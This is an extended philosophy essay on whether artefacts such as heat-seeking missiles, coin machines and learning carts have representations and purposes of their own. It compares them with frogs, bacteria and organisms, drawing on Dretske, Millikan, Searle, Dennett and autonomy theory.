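If only people ring doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell there indicates that someone is at the door. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels set them off, a ring would no longer indicate this. Indication can't be mistaken, because a bell that sometimes rings for squirrels doesn't indicate that a person is there. Dretske proposed that a state *represents* C if its function is to indicate C. A representation can be wrong because things don't always perform their functions.

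In the missile's case, engineers might test a seeker on a range where the only hot thing in the sky is a target aircraft. There, the seeker's signal indicates an aircraft, and they choose the design for that reason. In battle the sky also contains flares, so the signal no longer indicates an aircraft, but indicating one may still be its function. If so, a missile that follows a flare would be misrepresenting the flare as an aircraft.

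Dretske himself saw why this conclusion is too hasty. He discussed ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen and contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet nearby, you can lead them upwards to their death. This seems to be what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake". But the magnets' function could plausibly be to indicate either where there is little oxygen or the direction of the local magnetic field. If it is the direction of the field, the magnets worked perfectly, because the bar magnet changed the local field.

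The missile's seeker helps it find aircraft by registering heat, just as the magnets help the bacteria find sediment by registering a magnetic field, so the same difficulty arises. A second sensor wouldn't remove it. If the missile could also recognise an aircraft's outline, its state could stand for "heat or an outline of that shape", which a flare would still satisfy.

In 1986 Dretske replied that a creature has definite representations only if it can go on learning new signs of the same thing. A cat can learn that a rustle, a smell or a scratching in the wall means a mouse. Since it could always learn another sign, there is no complete list of signs for its state to stand for instead of the mouse. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies and stops learning. The cat's past thoughts would then lose their definite meaning at its death, which seems odd, though Dretske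 might answer that what counts is what the cat could have learned. A more serious problem is that his requirement would rule out misrepresentation by any inborn sense, and he later gave it up as a condition for having content.

Even so, the cat differs from an ordinary missile in an important way, because it can learn. A cat that has jumped at several rustling leaves may stop treating that rustle as a sign of mice. The missile's response to heat is fixed at the factory, so nothing that happens in flight could teach it to discount a flare as a sign of an aircraft.

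The bacteria are a less secure example than philosophers had supposed. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) explains that such bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere respond to high oxygen levels in the laboratory by swimming towards magnetic north, which would take them downwards. But researchers found one in New England that swims the opposite way. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports that this casts doubt on the accepted theory of what the magnetic steering achieves. On Dretske's approach, anyone who is unsure what the magnets are for should be equally unsure what they represent, whereas a missile's makers can tell us what they built its seeker for.

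### What the user of the signal needs

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Near a pond this is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a small, dark pellet rolling past, just as a heat-seeking missile will chase a flare.

Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's meaning depends on its "consumer", whatever uses the signal, and not on the sensor that produces it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the beavers nearby, which dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, even if beavers often give false alarms. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. It fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state in the frog's visual system means roughly "frog food there", so the frog that snaps at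 a pellet has made a mistake.

The consumer of the seeker's signal is the missile's steering system. Suppose the steering system's function is to bring the missile to an aircraft, and manufacturers kept building this type because earlier ones hit aircraft. Those missiles hit aircraft only when the heat they followed came from one. On these assumptions, the seeker's state means "aircraft there", so the missile is mistaken when it chases a flare.

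Millikan's approach also explains particularly well why the Patriot's prediction at Dhahran was wrong. The error grew in proportion to the system's running time and the target's speed, so an engineer who knew both could have worked out the Scud's true position from the false one. In one sense, then, the computer still held the correct information. The prediction was wrong because the next part of the system used it without correcting for the error, and could do its job only if the Scud was close to the predicted point.

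Mendelovici (2016) argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's can't allow for clean cases of "reliable misrepresentation", which means getting things wrong in the same way all the time. The Patriot is not a clean case, because its predictions were accurate for the first few hours after each restart. If no Patriot had ever predicted a position correctly, Millikan would have no past successes from which to work out what the prediction was supposed to match.

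A common complaint about her theory is that it puts too much into the content. A fly doesn't help a frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is waiting to eat the frog, so the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food there, and no crow nearby". Similarly, an air force benefits only when its missiles hit enemy aircraft, so the seeker's state would mean "enemy aircraft there". That seems far too much for a device that can't tell an aircraft from a flare, let alone an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

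Paul Pietroski illustrated the complaint with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation allows some kimu to detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it means red, since the kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think that there is food ahead, since it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

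Karen Neander argues instead that a sensory system represents what it was selected to respond to. Nutrition has no effect on a frog's eye, so the frog represents something small, dark and moving, and it is right about the pellet. A frog can still be wrong, as when certain brain injuries lead it to try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are not small, dark, moving objects of the right kind.

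By Neander's standard, a heat-seeking missile makes no mistake when it follows a flare, although this is the most familiar example of a missile's "mistake". Its seeker responds to heat, whether or not the heat comes from an aircraft. The missile does make a mistake if an electrical fault produces the signal when there is no heat. Neander also has a reason to say that the seeker's state represents a distant hot object rather than the radiation reaching the sensor, because the seeker responds to the radiation as a means of responding to the object. This seems the most natural result for the simple missile, since it fits what the seeker can detect and still allows for error.

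### Fodor's objection

Fodor once devised a teleological theory, then rejected it and became one of the strongest critics of the approach. Suppose that in the frog's natural surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't favour a fly-detector over a detector of small, dark, moving things. We can describe the frog's equipment either way, but if its content depends on which description we prefer, then no natural fact determines that content.

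The usual reply to Fodor's general claim about selection is that two features can always occur together even though only one of them explains why a trait survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts were selected for pumping. This is a good answer to the general claim, but it doesn't help with the frog. Frogs caught their food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and eating that food helped them survive. The detecting and the eating both belong to the chain of causes that explains why frogs have such eyes, so neither is a side effect like the heart's noise.

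The missile's history contains a similar chain. The seeker registered heat, this brought the missile to an aircraft's engines, the aircraft came down, and the air force ordered more missiles. Each step helps explain why factories kept making the seeker. If we want the seeker's function to settle what its signal means, we still have to choose a step, and Millikan and Neander choose different ones. Their theories do give definite answers, so Fodor is wrong if he means that nobody who appeals to selection can avoid indeterminacy. But Millikan and Neander need a further principle to reach those answers, and they disagree about what it should be.

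Marc Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and offers one based on explanation. Cameron Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, thinks that theories based on an agent's past have constant difficulty giving states definite contents while leaving room for error. Karl Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that some representations may simply be indeterminate, and compares this with vagueness. The word "bald" is meaningful even though there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Indeterminacy is easy to accept for a simple missile, because we predict the same flight whether we read its state as "heat there" or "aircraft there". But if there is no fact about which reading is correct, we can't say that the missile was definitely mistaken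 about the flare.

### What the specification settles

Unlike frogs, missiles have designers who wrote down what they were for. If the specification requires a missile to hit aircraft, then chasing a flare is an error, whether or not the seeker can tell the two apart. Fodor objects that natural selection can't favor catching flies over catching small, dark, moving things if the two always go together. This objection has much less force for missiles, because an engineer can intend a missile to hit aircraft rather than hot things, even if every hot thing in the sky is an aircraft.

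But a specification usually has several levels. The one for the whole missile may require it to hit aircraft, while the one for the seeker requires it to report the direction of the strongest heat. When the missile chases a flare, it fails the first requirement, but its seeker meets the second. Meeting the second helps to meet the first only if the strongest heat comes from an aircraft. The designers assumed that it would, and in this case they were wrong, but nothing inside the missile corresponds to that assumption.

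The people who use a missile can also change what counts as an error. Suppose an air force buys more of the same missiles to train its crews, who fire them at flares. A missile that flies to a flare has now done what it should, and one that goes after a passing aircraft has made a serious mistake. When a missile chases a flare, its circuits and the state of its seeker are the same as before. If that state has changed from wrong to right, it is only because people changed their plans, so the standard is theirs. We would expect this of derived intentionality. A flag that means "danger" on one beach can mean "safe to swim" on another if the lifeguards agree.

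The Patriot is harder to treat in this way. Its designers had planned for runs of a few hours, so one could argue that the system met its specification and that the army used it outside the intended limits. But the predicted position would have been 687 metres out whatever the contract said and whatever the army decided the system was for. The standard seems to come from the way one part of the machine depends on another. The same would apply to a tracking missile that came together by accident and so had no specification. If its computer predicted that a target would be at 22 degrees and the target was at 30, the missile would turn the wrong way. The fins respond to the computer's number whether or not anybody has interpreted it, which is one answer to the objection that the number is about a target only if somebody interprets it that way.

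A tracking missile detects some of its own errors, because it corrects its estimate whenever a new reading differs from the predicted bearing. "Wrong" therefore has a meaning within the machine, but a narrow one, because the computer only compares one bearing with another. If the missile settles on a flare, the flare soon moves much as the computer predicts, and the difference between the predicted and measured bearings shrinks towards zero, as it would if the missile were closing in on an aircraft.

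## Is the purpose the missile's own or its makers'?

Hitting a flare instead of an aircraft is normally an error for a heat-seeking missile, but it becomes a success if the air force decides to use flares for target practice. This makes it natural to think that the missile has no purpose of its own. Its makers wanted to bring down aircraft and chose every part for that reason, and a crew decides when to fire it and at what. On this view, the missile serves their purpose as a hammer serves a carpenter's.

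The fact that a missile serves its makers' purposes doesn't show that it has none of its own. A sheepdog serves the purposes of the people who bred and trained it, but it also has its own wants, such as food. The argument therefore needs the premise that a missile has no ends besides its makers'. Dennett and Haugeland describe how people usually arrive at this premise, using the example of a chess computer. The computer has the goal of beating its opponent, and some of its states are about positions on the board, but it still seems to be "only our tool or toy". They call this a persuasive theme and not really an argument. John Searle tried to supply one.

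### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three statements about thirst. The last column of the table applies his distinction to missiles.

| Statement | Kind of intentionality | What lies behind it | Missile counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am thirsty" | Intrinsic | A conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink | The pilot wants to hit the aircraft |
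| "My lawn is thirsty" | As-if | The lawn lacks water, and a person who lacked water would be thirsty | The missile wants to hit the aircraft |
| "*J'ai grand soif* means 'I am very thirsty'" | Derived | French speakers use the sentence in this way | The missile's map shows a hill |

Searle thinks derived intentionality is real. The French sentence literally has its meaning, although the same sounds might have meant something else or nothing. He doesn't count as-if intentionality as intentionality at all. He sees no harm in saying that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that his carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture, as long as nobody takes it literally. He also quotes a pharmacology article that credits the wall of the intestine with a "highly developed decision making ability" and calls it the "gut brain". He asks whether anyone really thinks there is no difference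 in principle between the gut wall and a brain.

Searle adds that denying the distinction leads to absurdity. A stone that someone drops falls a distance of

*s* = ½*gt*²

in time *t*. One could say that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows this rule in order to get there. Water running downhill would likewise be looking for the sea. Since everything obeys laws of nature, everything would have a mind.

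This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that regular behaviour is enough for wanting something, but it is less effective against the behavioural definitions of goals. A missile corrects its course, whereas a stone that lands on a ledge stays there. Water flows around boulders, but no part of the stream detects where the sea is and steers towards it. Searle could answer that his thermostat also has feedback and still doesn't perceive anything. But Nagel and the others defined goals so that a thing could have one without perceiving or wanting anything.

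Searle thought behaviour was neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mind, and his confidence that machines lack real mental states didn't come from how they behave. To him, behaviour mattered as evidence only because of its connection with an inner causal structure. He was quite sure that his computer and tape recorder were unconscious, but admitted he couldn't prove it. Few people would demand proof for a missile, but the question is harder for a machine that can plan.

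### A coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett denied that people have a special kind of intentionality that no artefact could have. He began his argument in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters, an example he also used with Haugeland. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, which "means" that a genuine quarter is there. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and an engineer could use physics to work out which ones. Dennett and Haugeland hold that only the shared intention of the machine's designers, builders, owners and users makes these cases errors.

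Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Those minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine works as it did before, but a US quarter now counts as a fake.

When the machine accepts its first Panamanian coin, it could be mistaking the coin for a quarter or correctly detecting a quarter-balboa. Even a counter that still shows how many coins it accepted in the United States doesn't seem to settle the question. Dennett answered that it depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the local drinks franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first detection is correct. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may start using it to detect quarter-balboas immediately afterwards.

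Searle could agree with this, since he too thinks people give machines their meanings. But Dennett applied the same reasoning to people. He imagined that a man named Jones travels to a planet with animals that look exactly like horses but belong to a different species. Many philosophers feel that when Jones sees one, he must either mistake it for a horse or correctly think it is one of the local animals, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thought there might be no fact about which of these Jones is thinking, just as there is no hidden fact about what the coin machine's state means.

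Even if Dennett is right about Jones, this shows only that what a person is thinking can be indeterminate, not that the thought gets its meaning from somebody else. If the journey has made Jones thirsty, the thirst is his own, however we settle the question about horses. Dennett's other thought experiment bears more directly on whose purposes they are.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

You want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you. You could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone may build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move out of danger.

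Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, so yours must be able to work out when to compete with them and when to form alliances. It will set itself goals you never thought of, some of which may take a century to reach. Despite your best efforts, another robot may even persuade it to stop protecting you.

Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything. Dennett replied that we are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described people and other organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't respond quickly to danger, but they survive through bodies that can. The robot's interests may diverge from the sleeper's, and ours may diverge from those of our genes, as when people decide not to have children. If the robot's goals are derived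 because it exists to keep the sleeper alive, then ours are derived too, from natural selection.

Dennett accepted this conclusion and insisted that derived intentionality can be perfectly real. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes a passage in which Dennett compares a shopping list in someone's head with one on paper. Dennett argues that what the items on both lists mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

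The comparison gives little support to the idea that an ordinary missile has a purpose of its own, because a missile makes no plans and sets itself no further goals. If Dennett's argument works, the fact that people built the missile to serve their purposes doesn't show that it lacks its own, but the argument gives no reason to think that it has one.

### How Searle can answer

One answer is that natural selection has no meanings to pass on. A French sentence gets its meaning from speakers who mean something by it, but genes don't mean anything. Dennett agreed that natural selection represents nothing and has no foresight, but replied that a chain of derivation has to end somewhere. He thought ending it in a blind process was an advantage, because then we don't have to explain minds by an earlier mind.

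That is an attractive account of how minds came to exist, but a thing's desires don't belong to whatever produced it. When a child is thirsty, for example, the thirst is hers and not her parents', even though she wouldn't exist without them.

Searle calls a state "intrinsic" if it is genuine and doesn't depend on how anybody uses or regards it. Evolution may have produced human thirst, but a thirsty person wants a drink whether or not anyone interprets her as wanting one. This seems enough to answer Dennett's claim that our intentionality is derived in the same way as that of maps and books, which do need somebody to use or interpret them.

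However, the same answer makes it harder to dismiss the robot. While you are asleep, nobody is using or interpreting its plans either, and it still acts on them. Having a maker can't disqualify it, so Searle needs another difference, which for him is consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, he argues that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible in principle to consciousness. On this view, you can have a desire without noticing it, but it must be the kind of state you could become aware of. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) argues that consciousness is a late and advanced product, not the foundation of all intentionality.

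If Searle is right, a missile has no purpose of its own because nothing in it is or could be conscious. The same would be true of a missile that nobody made, so who built the robot matters less than it first seemed.

### Is natural selection enough like an engineer?

Nanay makes two objections to a different part of Dennett's argument, the assumption that natural selection explains our traits the way a designer explains a machine's.

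His first concerns what selection can explain. An animal has a daughter and a son. A mutation gives the daughter a useful trait, and the son, who lacks it, dies young. The daughter passes the trait to her own offspring. Elliott Sober argued that mutation and inheritance fully explain why this grandchild has the trait, since its uncle's death had no effect on whether it inherited it. On this view, selection eliminates animals without the trait but doesn't give the trait to any animal. Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, so that later changes build on earlier ones that selection preserved. Nanay argues that Dennett has to take a side in this dispute before he can say that selection designed our minds.

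Nanay's second objection would hold even if selection does explain our traits. His shirt is white, he says, partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its whiteness "derived". An artefact's function is derived only if the design is enough to determine it, as it usually is. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to do that. With a heart, we have to add that it belongs to the same type as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured, and Nanay thinks we can't say what makes it the same type without circular reasoning.

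Shape can't determine whether two organs are the same type of thing, because a fish's heart differs from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared descent can't either, because an eagle's wing is descended from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, yet wings and forelegs are different types. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because Nanay observes that we would class the eagle's eyes with the amphibian's, but not its wings with the amphibian's forelegs, and that the only difference is that the eyes kept their function. The theory would then rely on function, which it was supposed to explain.

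This circle looks avoidable. A theory could define the function of both the wing and the eye as what the part did over the last few thousand generations that helped the birds leave descendants. Those functions would be flying and seeing, and the theory would not depend on whether the amphibian's limbs were of the same type. Evolved functions still differ from designed ones, because an engineer can give a corkscrew its function before any corkscrew has opened a bottle, whereas selection can only work on what earlier organisms have already done.

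### What a thing is there for

Larry Wright proposed an analysis in 1973 that covers both cases. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with decisively reorienting the debate. According to Wright, the function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the second. Similarly, a seeker is in a missile because it registers the direction of heat, and the missile exists because it can bring down aircraft. The "because" can refer to an engineer's choice or to natural selection, so a thing can have a purpose without a designer. Dennett gives the example of the newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The chick surely doesn't know why it does this, and no one planned it, but the behavior removes competitors for food.

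*Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes Robert Cummins's objection that what a heart does is "causally irrelevant to its presence". A heart can't pump anything until it exists, so its pumping can't be why it exists. The natural reply is that earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive to produce descendants with hearts. If Sober is right, this history explains why hearts are common but not why any particular animal has one.

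Some things that clearly have no purpose also meet Wright's two conditions. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a bigger one and the bigger one keeps the small one in place. The small rock is there because it supports the big one, and it supports the big one as a result of being there. Millikan's theory avoids this problem because it ties functions to a history of copying, and the rock isn't a copy of earlier rocks that did the same job. Hearts and mass-produced missiles are copies, so they still have functions.

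Wright's analysis gives the missile a purpose but doesn't settle whose purpose it is, because the explanation of the missile's behavior depends on what its makers wanted. To see how much the purpose depends on this history, we can imagine the same missile without it.

### A missile that nobody made

A storm in a scrapyard assembles, by chance, an object that matches a heat-seeking missile atom for atom, so no engineer could tell it from one made in a factory. It ignites and follows a passing airliner through three turns.

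By Wright's analysis, neither the scrapyard missile nor any of its parts has a purpose, because none of them is there because of what it does. By the behavioural definitions, the missile has the same goal as the factory missile, and it is just as dangerous to the airliner. These conclusions conflict only if "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing. It seems best to say that the scrapyard missile is directed at the airliner, or at least at its heat, but has no purpose.

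The missing history does affect what counts as failure. If the storm's missile over-corrected and always missed, we couldn't call it defective as we would a factory missile, because nobody meant it to hit anything and it isn't a copy of something that did. We can explain how a factory missile steers from its present construction, but we need its history to judge what it ought to do.

*Rethinking Biological Functions* proposes that a part's function is what it contributes to a goal. It rejects the idea that functions depend on a history of selection, because a new trait can help a bacterium survive straight away, and a newly invented gadget may have a clear function although evolution never selected it. On this view, the scrapyard missile's seeker would have a function from the start, because it helps the missile reach sources of heat.

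The gadget is not much of a problem for Wright, since the inventor's reason for making it explains why it is there. The bacterium is a better counterexample. But if we explain functions by goals, the seeker has a function only if the missile has a goal, so we can't use that explanation to show that the missile has one.

If an air force found the scrapyard missile and fitted it to an aircraft, the missile would acquire a purpose, as the coin machine does when it reaches Panama by mistake and someone decides to keep it. This purpose would be extrinsic and would not change how the missile steers. The missile was already directed towards heat before anyone had a use for it.

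### Where a goal comes from and whose it is

People who say that a missile's goal is really its makers' may mean that the goal originated with the makers, or that it still belongs to them and not to the missile. The first claim can be true without the second. A girl may take up the violin only because her father wants her to, but go on playing for her own pleasure after he has lost interest, so that a goal that originated with him is now hers. A purpose can also pass from one user to another. The coin machine's American designers gave it its original job, but in Panama it serves the franchise.

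A learning machine provides a test of whether the first claim implies the second. The builder of the light-seeking cart could give it a solar battery and let it learn what fraction *k* of the error to correct. The cart would start with a random value, try small changes, and keep those that make its battery charge faster. If *k* starts at −0.3, the cart turns away from the lamp, and an error of 40 degrees grows to 52 and then 67.6. After enough trials, *k* becomes positive and the cart turns towards the lamp.

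If someone then swaps the wires to the steering motor, the cart goes the wrong way for a while and learns to steer again. It therefore passes Perry's test for purpose, which his thermostat failed when an electrician connected it to a cooling unit. Wright's analysis also applies to the cart's own history. The cart turns towards light because such turns have charged its battery in the past, and no engineer specified them.

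The builder decided that the cart should keep whatever charges its battery, so its goal partly originated with her. But she may have wanted it to wait beside the lamp in her hall, and instead it learns to spend its days at a sunny window, where the battery charges faster but nobody wants the cart to be. It is still pursuing the end she gave it, charging its battery, but she cared about charging only as a way of getting it to the lamp. So a goal can originate in someone's decisions without belonging to that person.

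Dretske reached a similar view about the robot that guards the sleeper. He told Dennett that an artefact can't have original intentionality when it is made but could acquire it by learning. Fodor had objected to Dretske's theory, arguing that there is no definite point at which learning stops and a state's meaning is fixed. Dennett added that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its own meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for inborn states.

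Nanay, too, considers learning a more promising defence of machine minds than Dennett's. He says the usual strategy is to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived, and he finds this increasingly plausible because some systems have acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines. This defence doesn't apply to ordinary homing missiles, because they don't learn.

Even in the cart's case, a goal that isn't the builder's may not be the cart's own. It may belong to nobody, like the scrapyard missile's direction towards heat. The cart has learned to keep its battery charged, but if the battery runs flat, the builder can recharge it a year later and the cart will carry on as before, whereas a sheepdog would die if it went without food for a year.

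## Do living things have purposes that missiles lack?

Several philosophers think that animals have purposes of their own, and machines don't, because animals have to keep themselves alive. A bacterium is a better test of this view than a sheepdog. Both need food, but the sheepdog also learns, perceives and presumably feels, and any of these could be the reason it has purposes. The bacterium has no brain, and few people think it has experiences.

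### Swimming up a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. While they all turn the same way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell roughly straight ahead for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then swims in a new, largely random direction.

Receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar molecules, and the cell keeps a chemical record of how much they bound a few seconds earlier. If binding is increasing, the cell tumbles less often. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed, with a related species, that the bacteria compare concentrations at different times rather than at different places. They suddenly mixed swimming cells into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them. The solution was equally strong everywhere, but the cells swam smoothly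 for a while, as if climbing a gradient.

This is enough to get a bacterium to food. Suppose it swims at speed *v* along a line, and that its runs last *t*₁ seconds when it happens to head towards the sugar and *t*₂ seconds when it heads away. If both directions are equally common and each tumble takes *s* seconds, its average speed towards the sugar is

*v*(*t*₁ − *t*₂)/(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + 2*s*).

If a bacterium swims at 20 thousandths of a millimetre a second, in runs of 1.2 seconds toward an attractant and 0.8 seconds away from it, with a tumble of 0.1 seconds after each run, it gets closer by about 3.6 thousandths of a millimetre a second. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half minutes to get a millimetre closer.

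| | Direct-wired homing missile | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| What it registers | The direction of a source of heat | Whether the sugar around it is increasing |
| How it corrects its course | It turns towards the heat | It puts off its next random turn while sugar increases |
| What can mislead it | A flare | A chemical that attracts it but can't feed it |
| What happens if it fails | It flies on until its fuel runs out | It searches until its energy runs out |
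| What happens if it succeeds | It explodes | It feeds, grows and divides |

The missile steers better than the bacterium, because each of its corrections turns it in the right direction. Nothing in the bacterium registers where the sugar is. But McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that it recovers from constant deviations and keeps moving, on average, towards more food, and that it can start from anywhere in the gradient, so it shows both persistence and plasticity. It can also follow a decoy. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some substances it can't use and ignores others that it can.

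The clearest difference is that a living thing's survival can depend on reaching its goal. A missile is destroyed even if it hits its target, whereas a bacterium that finds no food eventually can't replace its worn-out proteins or maintain its outer membrane. Food also supplies the energy and materials for new receptors and filaments, so by steering well, the bacterium helps maintain the parts it steers with. It doesn't always need to steer, though. In a stirred flask of broth, a mutant that can't swim grows perfectly well because the food comes to it.

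How much the similarity in steering can prove depends on the kind of argument it supports. Nahas distinguishes two kinds of analogy. In the first, people infer unknown similarities from known ones. For example, some argued that other planets are probably inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and have moons. In the second, people compare only relations, as in "gloves are to hands as socks are to feet." On this reading, the feedback theorists of 1943 were drawing the second kind of analogy, comparing a torpedo's relation to its surroundings with a cat's relation to its own. Such a comparison can be exact without giving us any reason to think the torpedo resembles the cat in other ways.

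### Parts that produce one another

Immanuel Kant contrasted organisms with machines in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Both have an intricate order that matter alone seems very unlikely to produce, but organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no machine of Kant's time did. One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch never replaces a missing wheel. In a tree, the branches grow the leaves and the leaves feed the branches. Kant concluded that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others.

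By this standard, the bacterium and the missile are very different. The bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the membrane's materials. A missile's seeker moves the fins, but neither part helps make the other.

Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if purposes had shaped them, because there would never be a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws. He didn't claim to know that there really are purposes in nature, though many who cite him are less cautious. The biologist Ernst Haeckel later said that Darwin was the Newton whom Kant had ruled out, as Nahas recounts. Even if Haeckel was right about where organisms come from, their parts still produce one another, and a missile's parts don't. We need a further argument to show that this difference gives organisms a purpose.

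Hans Jonas argued in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) that an animal differs from a torpedo because it has needs, and perceives and moves in order to meet them. He granted that a torpedo has something like a sense organ and something like a limb, with feedback between them. He traced an animal's needs to metabolism, the constant exchange of material by which a body renews itself. Because an organism exists only by keeping itself going, it has a stake in what happens to it. A torpedo has no such stake, since a machine exists whether or not it is running.

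Jonas's contrast is too sharp as it stands. When food runs out, some bacteria turn into spores, which can lie inactive for years and then revive. A spore exists without keeping itself going, like the cart with the flat battery. "Need" is also ambiguous. If needing something involves caring about it, bacteria may have no needs. But if a thing needs whatever it would cease to exist without, a candle flame needs oxygen. The flame even helps to keep itself going, since its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, yet few people would say it has a purpose.

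### The autonomy theory

Álvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others have developed the autonomy theory to try to explain what the bacterium has and the flame lacks. In this theory, a constraint channels a process without being used up in it, as a pipe channels water. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes are constraints. Each eventually wears out, and the cell replaces it through processes that other constraints channel. When a system's constraints depend on one another in this way, the system has "closure", and supporters of the theory hold that it then has purposes of its own. The flame depends on a wick that it didn't make. The missile's wires and fins channel processes too, but those processes never produce wires or fins.

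This gives a standard for judging the parts. The body can't maintain itself, including the heart, unless the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate. A heart that pumps too slowly therefore fails by a standard that comes from the body, not from an engineer or the history of natural selection. A bacterium assembled by chance in a storm would have no evolutionary history, but its receptors would have a function as soon as it began to feed.

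McShea and Babcock test autonomy theory with a hurricane, which arises from warm, moist air and generates an eye and an eye wall that help the air to flow and so maintain the storm. The hurricane recovers from disturbances, but McShea and Babcock accept that it lacks closure. They call it teleological anyway, and think autonomy theorists overlook simple cases like this. An autonomy theorist can answer that recovering from a disturbance isn't enough for having a purpose, since the marble in the bowl does that. But a storm that produces even one of the structures it depends on has a little of what autonomy theorists value in a cell, so the line between storm and cell looks less sharp than they suggest.

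McShea and Babcock also object that the theory is mainly about staying the same. An embryo maintains itself, but it also develops into something quite different. Self-maintenance would not explain why a tadpole turns into a frog when it could stay a tadpole. Defenders of the theory can reply that a tadpole's organisation includes its development, but then "self-maintenance" has to include changing nearly everything about the animal.

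### When does failure matter to the thing that fails?

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the autonomy theory from bodies to behaviour. Each repetition of a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, much as a river deepens the bed that channels it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but an animal has a web of habits that support or hinder one another. For them, the standard of success is whether this web is maintained, and an animal's particular goals belong to a network of means and ends that serves the web.

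They describe goals as states towards which behaviour tends, as a ball in a bowl tends towards the bottom, but they see that tending towards a state isn't enough to make it a goal. If whatever state a thing ended up in counted as its goal, nothing could fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

They therefore set conditions on the whole course of an action. How it begins must depend on the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it. This condition also excludes the clock that happened to break down at the new year. During the action, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and try another route if something blocks the first. The outcome must also affect what the agent does next. It moves on to something else if it succeeds, and otherwise adjusts its attempt, finds other means, or gives up and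 turns to another goal that makes sense given the failure.

A homing missile corrects for gusts but does badly on the other conditions. A miss causes no change in it. Engineers could build a missile that turns round after a miss and approaches from another side, but Barandiaran and Rama's argument about a robot that stops when it completes a task would apply to it too. They say the robot may simply be following a list of instructions that ends there, in which case only an onlooker would count it as having succeeded. They ultimately exclude the improved missile because no self-maintaining organisation depends on the outcome, not because of its pattern of behaviour.

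Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the account with a mistake that infants of about 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant searches at A again. Infants do better if they stand instead of sitting, so the mistake isn't simply a false belief about where the toy is. Barandiaran and Rama locate the mistake in a conflict within the infant, between a habit of moving towards A and a briefer memory of the toy going to B.

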